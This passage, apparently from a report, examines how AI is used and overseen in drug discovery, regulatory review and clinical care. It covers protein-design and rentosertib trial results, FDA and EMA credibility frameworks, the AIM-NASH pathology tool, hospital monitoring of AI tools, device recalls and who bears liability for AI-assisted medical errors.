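These figures depend on errors being independent and the expert's repairs being correct, but agents may repeat the same mistake. Cao and colleagues claim that Mozi's safeguards "completely mitigate error accumulation", yet they also report that it sometimes repeated failed commands or invented settings for its tools. The best version answered only six of 28 difficult questions about drug discovery correctly. Newer language models outperform the ones it ran on, so its error rates are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

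### What physical tests show

A high score or a fluent explanation might sway someone reviewing a molecule's design, but neither changes whether the molecule binds in a laboratory test.

In November 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported laboratory tests of proteins that its models had designed using reasoning and computer code. The protein company Onava tested 322 small proteins, each intended to bind to one of five targets. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), 35 (10.9%) bound. GPT-6.2 designed the proteins' three-dimensional shapes, while specialised models supplied the amino acid sequences and selected the candidates for testing. The 10.9% success rate therefore reflects the work of several models and excludes designs that software had predicted to be weak.

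For comparison, the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised model for designing proteins, reported a success rate of 19%. The two figures come from separate experiments, so they do not show which model is better. Success also varied widely between targets. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) reports 18 successes for IL-17A, a protein involved in inflammation, but only one for TrkA, which is involved in pain. Scientists seeking a drug that acts on TrkA would have had one design to work with.

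A second round of tests had much higher success rates. The models redesigned the binding loops of six small antibody fragments, and 128 of the 182 new versions bound (70%). This task was easier because the models started from proteins that already worked.

These tests showed that nearly 90% of the designs failed at their basic purpose of binding, without a scientist having to judge each one. But binding is an early and fairly cheap test. As oaoage notes, scientists have yet to test whether the proteins avoid other targets, remain stable, have a useful effect and are safe. Someone also has to decide how strongly a protein must bind to count as a success, and which of the 35 deserve more work.

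Rentosertib has gone much further. It is an oral drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI both to identify its target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. In 2025 Xu, Ren and colleagues reported the phase 2a trial in *Nature Medicine*. They randomly assigned 71 patients in China to one of four groups for 12 weeks:

- 17 patients took a placebo.
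- 18 took 30 mg once a day.
- 18 took 30 mg twice a day.
- 18 took 60 mg once a day.

The researchers measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the group taking 60 mg once a day (plausible range 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by an average of 20.3 ml in the placebo group (plausible range from a fall of 116.1 to a rise of 75.6). The other two groups showed no clear gain.

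The difference of about 119 ml is encouraging, since the disease usually makes breathing steadily worse. But the groups were tiny, and by a rough calculation from the two ranges, the true difference could be anywhere from about 10 ml in favour of the placebo to 250 ml in favour of the drug. Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that progresses over years.

The trial's main purpose was to assess safety. At least one adverse event occurred in 70.6% of patients on placebo, 72.2% on the lowest dose and 83.3% in each of the other two groups. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the adverse events that most often led patients to stop treatment. A chemist could not have determined from the molecule's structure how many patients would tolerate it.

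Rentosertib has since entered phase 3. *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (Insilico Medicine, 2026) announced the trial in July, and Insilico Medicine (2026) reported in September that the first patient had received a dose. Griffin (2026), in *The Arising*, a physician's newsletter, discusses evidence that the drug also shifts "aging clocks", which estimate a person's biological age. Griffin argues that breathing and safety remain the decisive tests, which is the right priority for someone like Helen, who wants to climb the stairs.

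McTiernan (2026), in *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial*, calls rentosertib "AI-designed", and Insilico calls it "AI-empowered" and "generative AI-driven". These labels don't specify which decisions scientists made. Success in phase 3 would show that a drug from this process can work, but not that AI chose better than chemists would have, because the trial only compares patients on the drug with other patients.

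### What scientists should still decide

As AI agents become more capable, drug companies have to decide which choices to leave to them. In *As AI agents mature, the question becomes*, Singh asks Nick Lynch, a consultant who spent more than 13 years at AstraZeneca, "what is the human actually for, once the agents become capable?"

Suzuki and colleagues value human guidance now, but ultimately want to connect their software to robots that make and test molecules in a fully autonomous cycle. They hope this will let small laboratories do work that now requires a large company. The argument for autonomy is strongest for choosing which molecules to make. Ock and colleagues cite estimates of more than 10^60 possible drug-like molecules, so any chemist's experience covers a tiny fraction of them. Chemists also disagree with one another, and they can correct a bad choice within weeks by testing the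 molecule. If an agent's molecules succeed as often as the chemists' do, requiring approval mostly slows the work.

Defenders of human control can reply that an autonomous cycle improves only what somebody has told it to measure. Ock and colleagues' own agent, AgentD, revised a pool of 100 molecules and raised the number with a good drug-likeness score from 34 to 55, but nobody had made the molecules or tested them in cells. A robotic laboratory could do both. It would not necessarily fix the problem with OrchestRA's diabetes molecule, because a robot could confirm that the molecule blocks HNF1B and record a success.

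Some decisions depend on values as well as predictions. A company has to choose which diseases to work on and how much risk to the liver to accept in exchange for easier breathing. Patients may disagree with its scientists about that tradeoff, and a more accurate AI agent would not resolve the disagreement.

It is harder to decide whether scientists or agents should choose the target. A mistake there is expensive, which favours human review. But people have chosen nearly all the targets so far, and most drugs that enter clinical trials still fail. Agents might choose better, but each choice takes years to prove right or wrong, so evidence that they do will accumulate slowly. Until there is enough of it, a sensible arrangement is for agents to propose targets and biologists to approve them. The biologists would then check the target again once there is a molecule whose effect they can compare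 with the cause of the disease.

People should still decide whether to give a drug to a person for the first time, even if agents become better at predicting toxicity. The volunteer bears the risk, often with no prospect of benefit, and is entitled to know who judged it acceptable and to question them. An agent can still help by looking for dangers that the toxicologists missed.

Unlike a hospital, a drug company can test its experts' choices between molecules without risk to patients, by making molecules that its chemists rejected. It could divide its next batch at random, with the agent choosing the molecules in one half and chemists choosing from the agent's suggestions in the other. The laboratory would then test them all without knowing who chose which. If the agent's molecules each had a 10% chance of success and the chemists' had a 20% chance, about 200 molecules in each group would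 usually be enough to detect the difference. Onava tested 322 proteins in one round for OpenAI, so an experiment of roughly this size is feasible, at least for molecules that are cheap to make.

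## How regulators judge AI evidence about medicines

Regulators let drug companies decide whether chemists or AI agents choose their molecules. They start to examine AI when a company relies on AI output to show that a medicine is safe, effective or well made. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance, covers laboratory and animal studies, clinical trials, manufacturing and the period after approval, but not drug discovery. The EU AI Act similarly exempts AI systems built and put into service solely for scientific research and development.

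### Why discovery is exempt

The usual argument for these exemptions is that later tests make them safe. A molecule chosen by an AI agent has to pass the same animal studies and clinical trials as one chosen by a chemist. If software wrongly predicts that Helen's lung drug won't harm the liver, those tests should reveal the mistake, and they provide better evidence about the drug than inspecting the software would.

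One objection is that trials test only the drugs a company puts forward. They cannot show that a model ranked a better molecule too low, or that it favoured a target that matters less in populations missing from its data. Trials also miss rare harms. By the rule of three, if none of the 3,000 patients in a trial develops liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. The first volunteers also bear the risk of any harm the animal studies missed.

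Most of these problems also affect drugs that chemists choose, so they are weak reasons to regulate AI in particular. The exemption would be harder to defend if generators learned to produce molecules that pass the standard safety tests but are harmful in ways those tests don't measure. The good drugs that a ranking model misses are a real loss, but a regulator could not easily find them by inspecting the model.

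The same software can fall inside or outside FDA's framework, depending on how it is used. A company that uses a toxicity model to rank molecules is doing discovery, which the framework excludes. If the company later uses the model's predictions to justify running fewer animal studies, the framework applies. FDA also excludes AI that only makes work more efficient, such as software that drafts an application, as long as it does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results.

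### The seven-step framework

FDA wants companies to establish a model's "credibility", meaning justified trust in how it performs a particular task. It proposes seven steps:

1. Define the question that the model will help answer.
2. Define the model's context of use, including its role and any other evidence that will help answer the question.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to establish the model's credibility for that use.
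5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for that use.

FDA encourages companies to discuss the risk and the plan with the agency before step 5. It may ask for very little information about a low-risk model, but it may want details of a high-risk model's design, training data and tests. The test data should be independent of the data used to build the model, and could come from a different trial or health system.

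If a person will work with the model, FDA recommends evaluating "the human-AI team, rather than just the performance of the model in isolation". Its guidance on clinical decision support is less demanding, because a developer can qualify for the exemption without measuring whether clinicians catch errors.

A model that falls short at step 7 can still be useful. The company can add other evidence, test the model more rigorously, improve its data, introduce safeguards, change the modelling approach or narrow the model's use.

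A US government database still listed the FDA guidance as a draft in July 2026, and even a final version would not be binding.

### How other evidence lowers model risk

Model risk combines model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is how much the AI's output contributes to the answer compared with other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious the harm from a wrong answer could be and how likely that harm is.

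FDA gives the example of a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use a model to predict each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory values, and to send low-risk participants home. The model risk is high because both the model's influence and the consequence of an error are high. Nothing else determines who goes home, and someone wrongly sent home could have the reaction far from treatment.

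Suppose the trial has 1,000 participants, of whom 20 will have the reaction, and the model labels 700 people low-risk, including four of the 20. If the model alone decides, those four will be at home when they fall ill. Now suppose the company keeps everyone for six hours and then does a blood test that detects three-quarters of developing reactions. On average, only one of the four would go home. The model's influence is lower because the decision also depends on the blood test, but the consequences of a wrong decision are still serious.

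Adding a doctor's signature would not reduce the model's influence if she sees only the label "low risk" before approving the discharge, because the decision would still rest on the model's evidence. She has to contribute evidence of her own, such as an examination or what the participant tells her about past reactions.

In FDA's other example, an AI camera system in a factory checks the fill level of every vial of an injectable drug. FDA rates the consequence of a wrong volume as high, but rates the model's influence as low because staff also measure a sample of vials from each batch. It therefore rates the overall risk as medium.

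That rating seems generous for rare faults. If one vial in 1,000 is underfilled and staff measure 20, they have only about a 2% chance of catching one. Sampling would quickly reveal a machine that was underfilling the whole batch, but the camera system would be almost the only protection against an occasional underfilled vial.

### The joint principles of January 2026

In January 2026 FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the EU, published ten shared principles. EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) applies to AI that generates or analyses evidence from nonclinical studies onwards. Five of the principles concern people's roles:

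- **Principle 1:** AI should align with ethical and "human-centric" values.
- **Principle 2:** oversight should be proportionate to the model risk and the context of use.
- **Principle 5:** experts in both the technology and its use should take part throughout its life.
- **Principle 8:** tests should cover the complete system, including how people and the AI interact.
- **Principle 10:** users and patients should get plain-language information about the AI's performance and limits.

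None of the principles requires a person to approve each output. Principle 8 is the most useful because a company can apply it by measuring how reviewers respond to correct and incorrect outputs. Principle 1 is too general to settle any dispute about a particular system.

The principles are not law, but they may fill a regulatory gap in Europe. In *The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles*, the law firm Simmons & Simmons (2026) expects that the AI Act's high-risk requirements, including the duty to design for human oversight, will not apply to most uses of AI in a medicine's life cycle.

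### AIM-NASH and the pathologist

Both agencies have accepted an AI tool that reads liver biopsies in trials of drugs for MASH, a severe fatty liver disease formerly called NASH. Pathologists score each biopsy for fat (0–3), inflammation (0–3), ballooning (swelling of damaged liver cells; 0–2), and scarring (0–4). The scores help determine who can join a trial and whether the drug worked.

Experts often disagree about these scores. EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) reports that pairs of pathologists gave the same score only 45% of the time for inflammation and 62% for scarring. Trials therefore often use two readers, with a third to settle disagreements. The company PathAI developed AIM-NASH, now called AIM-MASH AI Assist (PathAI, 2025), so that one pathologist using it could replace the panel.

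The pathologist first checks that the sample, stain and scan are good enough, and looks for signs of other disease. She then reviews the AI's four scores. Under the procedure the EMA accepted, she approves a score if it is within one point of her own. If it differs by two points, she rejects it and a second pathologist reviews the slide. If the two pathologists cannot agree, the first one's score is final.

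A one-stage difference in scoring can matter a great deal, because these trials often define success as a one-stage improvement in scarring. Suppose a patient starts at stage 3, and after treatment the pathologist sees stage 2 but the AI gives stage 3. If the pathologist approves the AI's score, the trial records no improvement for that patient.

PathAI tested the full procedure on about 1,500 biopsies from trials of three drugs. It compared the scores with those of an expert panel, using a statistic called weighted kappa:

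weighted kappa = 1 − (average gap between the scores ÷ average gap expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 when two sets of scores agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as much as they would by chance. If the scores differ by 0.4 points on average, and chance alone would produce an average gap of 1 point, kappa is 0.6.

| Feature | Pathologist alone | AI with pathologist | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
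| Fat | 0.674 | 0.677 | 0.675 |
| Inflammation | 0.297 | 0.419 | 0.416 |
| Ballooning | 0.414 | 0.563 | 0.562 |
| Scarring | 0.645 | 0.653 | 0.636 |

Pathologists using the AI agreed with the panel clearly more than unaided pathologists did on inflammation and ballooning, and about as much on fat and scarring. But the AI alone did almost as well. A pathologist's review raised kappa, a measure of agreement, by 0.017 for scarring and by no more than 0.003 for the other features.

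The one-point rule largely explains this, because only two-point disagreements could change a score. Depending on the feature, pathologists differed from the AI by one point in 15–22% of cases and by two points in fewer than 2%.

A good argument for the rule is that pathologists often differ from one another by a point, so many of their one-point corrections would replace a right score with a wrong one. PathAI could test this by counting how often the panel sided with the pathologist when the pathologist and the AI differed by one point. If the panel usually did, the rule is discarding useful corrections. The pathologist's check of the sample is also useful in a way the kappa figures don't measure, because the AI might score a slide that nobody should use.

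The tool also made pathologists much more consistent with each other. When several of them used it on the same slides, kappa between pairs was at least 0.906 for every feature, while without it no pair exceeded 0.735. Consistency is useful in a trial, but agreement between pathologists does not establish that they are accurate.

The results were weaker for early disease. When pathologists separated little or no scarring (stages 0 and 1) from later stages, kappa was 0.497 with the AI and 0.539 without it. The difference was uncertain, and the true loss could have exceeded 0.1, the limit PathAI had set for its main comparisons. Pathologists with the AI were better at recognising stages 2 and 3 but worse at ruling them out. Many MASH trials recruit patients at those stages, so trials using the tool could admit some people whom a panel would exclude.

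The choice of reader can change a trial's result. When researchers used the AI alone to rescore a trial of the drug pegbelfermin, they found a statistically significant benefit that the original pathologist's scores had not shown. In a trial of semaglutide, the lower doses looked less effective with the AI's scores. EMA was reassured because the changes went in both directions, which is some evidence against a systematic bias in favour of drugs. However, it had only five rescored trials.

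### What each agency accepted

EMA's committee for human medicines approved AIM-NASH in February 2025 as an aid to a single pathologist. Companies can use it in phase 2 and 3 trials to select patients and measure results, but only with one model of scanner. The approval covers a locked version of the software. Major changes might require a new approval, and a company that applies to sell a drug must report even minor changes to the tool.

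EMA also worried that a trial might depend mainly on AI scores, with people scoring only the slides where they had rejected the AI's score. It advises companies to check whether a drug's apparent effect changes when they use the AI's scores for those slides instead. All the validation data came from the United States, so EMA recommends including pathologists from other regions in any future validation.

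FDA (2025) qualified the tool in December, the first time it had qualified an AI drug development tool. It based its decision on evidence that pathologists using the AI agreed with expert consensus about as well as individual pathologists did. FDA described pathologists using the tool as "fully responsible for final interpretation" and able to accept or reject the AI's scores, but did not give a threshold for rejection in its announcement.

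Holding the pathologist fully responsible fits poorly with the one-point rule in the procedure EMA accepted. If she sees stage 2 and signs for stage 3, she is answering for a score she would not have given. It would be more accurate to hold her responsible for sample quality and for catching large errors, and to hold PathAI and the trial's sponsor responsible for the accuracy of the scores within one point.

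### Annex 22 and medicine factories

In July 2025 the European Commission proposed adding an annex on AI, Annex 22, to the EU's rules on good manufacturing practice. The consultation closed that October, and a final version could differ from the draft.

For tasks that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, the draft would allow only models that stay fixed after training and always give the same output for the same input. Manufacturers would not be able to use language models for these tasks. FDA's draft is more permissive, since the agency expects some manufacturing models to adapt by themselves and asks companies to monitor and manage the changes.

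Annex 22 would also set requirements for manufacturers that test a model less thoroughly because an operator will make the final decision. They would have to define the operator's responsibility, keep records of the reviews, and monitor the operator's training and performance as they do for other manual work. For critical tasks, the operator might have to check every output.

When an operator reviews the vials that a camera system marks as acceptable, the manufacturer could test her by mixing in some underfilled vials and counting how many she catches, then repeating the test at the end of a long shift. The draft does not specify such a test, but it would be a natural way to monitor her performance, and the test vials would never need to reach patients.

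### AI in FDA's own reviews

FDA staff also use AI in their work. In June 2025 FDA launched Elsa, a language model that employees, from scientific reviewers to inspectors, use for tasks such as summarising reports of side effects, comparing drug labels and reviewing trial protocols. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that in December the agency announced plans to expand its use of AI agents in pre-approval reviews, inspections and administration. The number of AI uses that FDA reported rose by 148% between 2024 and 2025.

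Some reviewers found that early versions of Elsa invented studies. With a later version, Elsa 4.0, FDA announced a plan to connect it to HALO, a platform that combines more than 40 of the agency's sources of applications and data. FDA said staff could then search the data without uploading documents to each chat. This access could make invented studies less likely and easier to detect, but it would not ensure that Elsa's summaries are complete.

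Suppose a company submits 2,000 descriptions of side effects, and Elsa's summary leaves out three cases of liver injury. A reviewer who checks every statement in the summary against the records will find them all correct. She will find the missing cases only if she searches the records herself or reads enough of them. The company's account of the side effects may not help, because a language model may have drafted it and missed the same cases.

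The checks on this work are less clear than those FDA recommends to companies. When it announced the AI agents, the agency said their use was optional for staff and that the systems included human oversight. That does not specify how much of a summary a reviewer has to verify. The credibility framework is for companies and others who submit evidence, so it does not apply to Elsa.

It is also uncertain who will set the rules. Bilodeau reports that Marty Makary, the commissioner who championed Elsa, has left, along with the chief AI officer and the acting chief information officer. The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, says AI remains a top priority. But Tala Fakhouri, a listed contact for FDA's 2025 draft guidance, told Bilodeau that the leadership and governance of the agency-wide work were now "unclear". FDA (2026) has since adopted the term "super intelligence" for all AI, under an executive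 order.

FDA could apply its own advice about testing the human-AI team. It could take old applications with known safety problems, remove mentions of some of them from Elsa's summaries, and give the summaries and full records to reviewers who had not seen the applications. The share of omissions they found would indicate how much checking a summary needs, and no pending drug decision would depend on the result.

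## Monitoring after launch and responsibility for harm

EMA approved AIM-NASH only as a locked version of the software and for one model of scanner. Hospitals can rarely keep conditions that stable, because their patients, records and software all change after they install an AI tool. Often nobody has the job of checking whether the tool still works.

### Why a system that passed its tests can get worse

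In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Finlayson and colleagues wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021 that the hospital did this because its Covid-19 patients differed from those it usually treated and the model, made by the records company Epic, was producing false alerts.

Changes in record-keeping are harder to notice. Suppose software recommends a dose of one of Helen's medicines based partly on a kidney test, and the hospital's laboratory then changes the test's code. The software can no longer find her result. If its developer programmed it to treat a missing result as normal, it will keep recommending doses that look plausible.

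A software update can raise a tool's average accuracy and still make it worse for some patients or at some hospitals. AstraZeneca's developers could take a week or more to test ChatInvent after each change of language model, but a hospital that receives an update overnight doesn't have time for that testing.

A tool can also fail because staff use it for something its developer never tested. Suppose the tool that reads Helen's scan flags 90% of people with scarring and wrongly flags 10% of people without it. In the lung clinic where the developer tested it, 200 of every 1,000 patients have scarring. The tool flags 180 of them and 80 of the other 800, so 69% of its flags are right. The hospital then runs it on every chest scan, and only 20 of every 1,000 of these patients have scarring. The tool now flags 18 of them and 98 of the other 980, so 16% of its flags are right. Most of these flags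 would mislead a radiologist who had learned to trust the tool in the clinic.

### What a working monitor needs

To monitor the scan tool, the hospital has to choose an outcome to measure, something to compare it with, a limit that triggers an alarm, and a person who can switch the tool off.

The most useful outcome to track is the accuracy of the tool's readings. Overrides are easier to count, but their number may hardly change if reviewers don't notice the tool getting worse, as in the heart-sound experiment. The hospital could instead pick 200 scans at random each month and ask a radiologist to read them without seeing the AI's output. It would then compare the tool's error rate on those scans with its error rate on the hospital's patients before launch. If the earlier rate was 5%, the hospital should expect about ten errors in each monthly sample.

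The number will vary by chance, so the alarm limit has to be higher than ten. The table compares two possible limits.

| Alarm limit | False alarms if the error rate is still 5% | Chance of an alarm in the first month after the rate doubles to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 16 errors | About one every two years | 86% |
| 20 errors | About one every 30 years | 53% |

The lower limit is better here, because a false alarm takes a few days to investigate, while a missed decline could affect hundreds of patients. But neither limit would reliably catch a small decline, or a large one that affects only a few patients. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* warns that a system can stay accurate overall while getting worse for one hospital, patient group or generation of equipment. It recommends tracking these separately, along with false alarms, follow-up tests and patients' outcomes. It also recommends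 that hospitals approve each update against criteria set in advance and be able to return to the previous version.

The person in charge should be able to switch the tool off the same day, without the vendor's permission. Radiologists also need a plan for working without it, especially if the hospital has cut staff since it bought the tool.

For many AI tools, hospitals learn late, or never, whether an output was correct. A hospital may not know for two years whether a shadow on a scan was cancer. A correct sepsis alert can also look false in the data, because if it leads a doctor to treat the patient in time, the patient may never develop sepsis. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, concludes that researchers still have to establish which measurements should trigger action and how to audit a system when there are few correct answers to check it against.

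### Oversight in 12 deployments

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of AI systems in clinical use. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to oversee the system after launch. The reviewers also published a six-point checklist covering design through maintenance.

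Yesil's title goes further than this evidence supports. A paper about a launch may leave out what happened later, and some hospitals may monitor their tools without writing about it. With only twelve studies, even if they were a random sample, a count of zero would be compatible with up to about 22% of deployments reporting such a mechanism. Still, teams that publish are probably more careful than average, so it is worrying that none of them described one.

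### What device recalls reveal

Manufacturers sometimes discover a problem with a device after launch and recall it. In the United States, a recall does not always remove a device from use, because the manufacturer may be able to correct it with new software or instructions.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied all 903 AI-enabled devices on the FDA's list up to August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), with half of those recalls coming within about 15 months of authorisation. The researchers searched the FDA's database of problem reports and safety notices from 18 European countries, and sorted the problems into standard categories. They used a statistical model to estimate how each problem and each feature of a device related to the time until recall.

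| Clinical study of the device's performance | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Devices without a clinical study were three times as likely to be recalled as those with one, but much of that gap may come from other differences between them. After adjustment, the recall rate for devices with missing information was 39% higher than for devices with a study, with a plausible range from 16% lower to about three and a half times as high. Ren and colleagues counted this as evidence of increased risk because they estimated at least an 80% probability that the risk was higher, a lenient standard.

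The causes of the recalls are less clear than the paper's summary suggests, because the paper counted problems that somebody had reported about a device at some point, not the manufacturers' reasons for recalling it. Problems with use, which the summary says "most often triggered recalls", appeared in reports about 12 of the recalled devices, software problems in reports about 11, and problems with output in reports about 10. Some recalls may have had nothing to do with AI, since devices that combined software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone.

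An earlier study, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025), covered 950 devices, 60 of which accounted for 182 recall events. According to Healthcare Dive, the most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement, followed by delays or loss of function. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which is a good reason to monitor most closely at the start.

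A recall rate of 4.8% may understate how many devices have problems, because someone has to notice a problem before a manufacturer can act on it. In Ren and colleagues' data, 22 of the 43 recalled devices did not appear in either source of problem reports. The researchers matched reports by name and may have missed some, but a hospital that relied on these sources would have had no warning for about half of the recalled devices. Most devices also launched without proof that they benefit patients. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) linked only 34 of the devices to registered prospective trials. Only three devices had studies that measured outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

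### Voluntary guidance for US hospitals

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits many US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published joint guidance on the responsible use of AI. Its seven elements include a governance structure, ongoing quality monitoring, risk and bias assessment, staff training, and confidential reporting of safety events. In May 2026 the coalition added playbooks with basic controls for organisations of different sizes, according to the law firm Baker Donelson's *AI Governance in Health Care*.

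All of this is voluntary. The Joint Commission also offers a certificate, but it covers the hospital's governance, not its individual AI products, so a certified hospital could still use a poor sepsis model. US hospitals have no general federal duty to monitor their AI systems, whereas Article 26 will impose such a duty in the EU.

The guidance may still acquire some legal force. In a negligence lawsuit, a court asks what a reasonable hospital would have done, and a patient's lawyer could cite the guidance as evidence. The law firm Baker Donelson calls it "a new standard of care" in a heading. That is premature, but the firm is right that monitoring records could help a hospital show it took reasonable care.

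The firm also advises hospitals to test each tool on their own patients, even if the FDA has cleared it, and to negotiate contracts that require notice of updates and let them pause a tool or return to an earlier version. The Epic sepsis model's record supports local testing. Wong and colleagues reported in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021 that at Michigan the model had missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. Their data came from before the pandemic, so Covid-19 did not cause the poor results. Small hospitals may struggle to pay for such tests.

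### Who answers for a reviewed mistake

Suppose Helen's hospital changes the laboratory code for her kidney test, and the dosing software can no longer find the result. The software recommends the full dose, her specialist approves it, and the drug builds up in her blood until she needs dialysis. Even though the specialist reviewed the recommendation, it is far from clear who should be held responsible for the harm.

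A court would ask whether a reasonable specialist would have approved the dose. If the screen showed that the kidney test was missing, or if specialists normally check it before prescribing this drug, Helen has a strong case against him. If the screen showed "kidney function: normal", her case is weaker.

The hospital controlled the change that caused the error. It could have tested the software after the new code came in, or noticed that the share of patients with normal kidneys had jumped overnight. It may be liable for its own carelessness and, if the specialist is its employee, for his as well. But Helen would need the hospital's internal records to find out that the code had changed.

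The developer chose to treat a missing result as normal, which looks like a defective design. But US courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product, which makes such a claim harder to bring. In many states, a manufacturer can also meet its duty to warn by informing the doctor, which would shift responsibility back to the specialist. The hospital may also have agreed in its contract to cover the developer's legal costs. A bill in the US Senate, the AI LEAD Act, would let people sue AI developers under federal law for defective design or failure to warn. A 2024 EU directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product.

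A lawsuit is only one way to hold someone responsible. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) distinguishes legal liability from professional accountability, institutional governance and regulatory oversight. It describes an "accountability vacuum" where nobody has clearly assigned these duties or carries them out. Helen might win compensation from the hospital while the software continues to recommend the wrong dose for other patients.

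### The position that the physician answers

In April 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license and discipline US doctors, adopted a policy that physicians are responsible for how they use AI and should answer for resulting harm. A physician should be able to explain why following a recommendation was appropriate, and should also have a reason for departing from one. A speaker at a panel of the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, likewise told physicians that they are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes", according to Medical Economics.

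This gives Helen one identifiable person to question and gives the specialist a reason to look before he approves. It also prevents doctors from blaming the software for mistakes they should have caught.

But it can assign blame for errors that a reviewer had no way to see. The specialist could not have discovered the new laboratory code by considering Helen's case more carefully. If he is held responsible anyway, the hospital and the developer, who could have prevented the error easily, have less reason to do so. A medical board could avoid this by judging whether he read what was on the screen, checked what specialists normally check, and had a reason for his decision.

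The AMA made a similar objection in October 2026, arguing that physicians should not have to protect patients from harm by AI when they have little control over how companies build the software and hospitals deploy it (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). Its liability framework assigns separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organisations that use AI. The framework also targets contracts that shift vendors' legal costs to others (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*).

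The AMA represents doctors, who would benefit from sharing the liability, but its argument fits Helen's case well. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, reports on doctors' demand for legal protection. A simple exemption would be worse for patients than shared liability, because it could leave Helen with nobody to sue unless the law also made someone else liable.

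### How mock jurors judge doctors who reject AI advice

In an experiment published in the *Journal of Nuclear Medicine* in 2021, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 US adults to judge invented malpractice cases. In each case, a doctor chose a drug dose after receiving an AI's advice and harmed the patient. When the AI recommended the standard dose, participants judged the doctor more favourably if he had followed the advice. When it recommended an unusual dose, rejecting the advice gave him no similar protection.

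In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Bernstein and colleagues had participants read about a radiologist who had overlooked a brain bleed or a lung cancer. For the brain bleed, about 73% sided with the patient if an AI had detected the problem, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too. For the cancer, the figures were about 79% and 64%. Fewer participants sided with the patient when they learned how often the AI raised false alarms.

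The participants read short summaries on their own, while real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with one another, so the percentages may not carry over to a courtroom. The direction of the effect is still a problem for human review. A radiologist who correctly dismisses 50 false alarms will never face a jury over them, but she may face one if she dismisses a real finding. Like the endocrinologist who disagreed with an AI about a thyroid nodule, she is legally safer accepting a flag she thinks is mistaken. Telling jurors the false-alarm rate would help, but the hospital can supply that rate only if it has monitored the tool.

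### Whether clinicians should keep treatment decisions

Professional bodies want doctors to keep their central role as AI improves. The AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (August 2026) lists five lasting responsibilities: preserving trust through human connection, exercising clinical judgement, leading changes in medical practice, overseeing the responsible use of technology, and advancing the profession. It acknowledges that individual tasks will move to software, patients or other staff. But it gives no test for deciding which tasks, so it offers little help if an AI becomes better than physicians at one they want to keep.

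*The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) summarises an argument that two physicians, Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, made in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October. They accept that AI can already match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks, but they argue that choosing a treatment is different because it often has no single correct answer. Clinical trials may not include patients like the one being treated, and the patient may care about something the trial did not measure. Someone has to decide which risks to accept and then answer for the result. In their view, the clinician's responsibility is real only if she still reasons about the decision and has a stake in what happens.

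That condition is demanding, since it excludes a doctor who signs a hundred AI outputs a day. The argument is strongest for choices like Helen's, between easier breathing and unpleasant side effects, and weaker for treatment decisions with an agreed target. In a small randomised trial from 2023, patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. The mock-jury experiments suggest that having a stake can also distort a doctor's judgement. Although a company can pay compensation for harm, it cannot sit down with Helen and explain why it thought the risk was worth taking.

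The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors took the opposite side in *JAMA* in August. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* argues that AI alone will probably be better than doctors, whether or not the doctors use AI, at gathering information, diagnosing patients, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing chronic disease. If so, keeping a doctor in the loop would make care worse.

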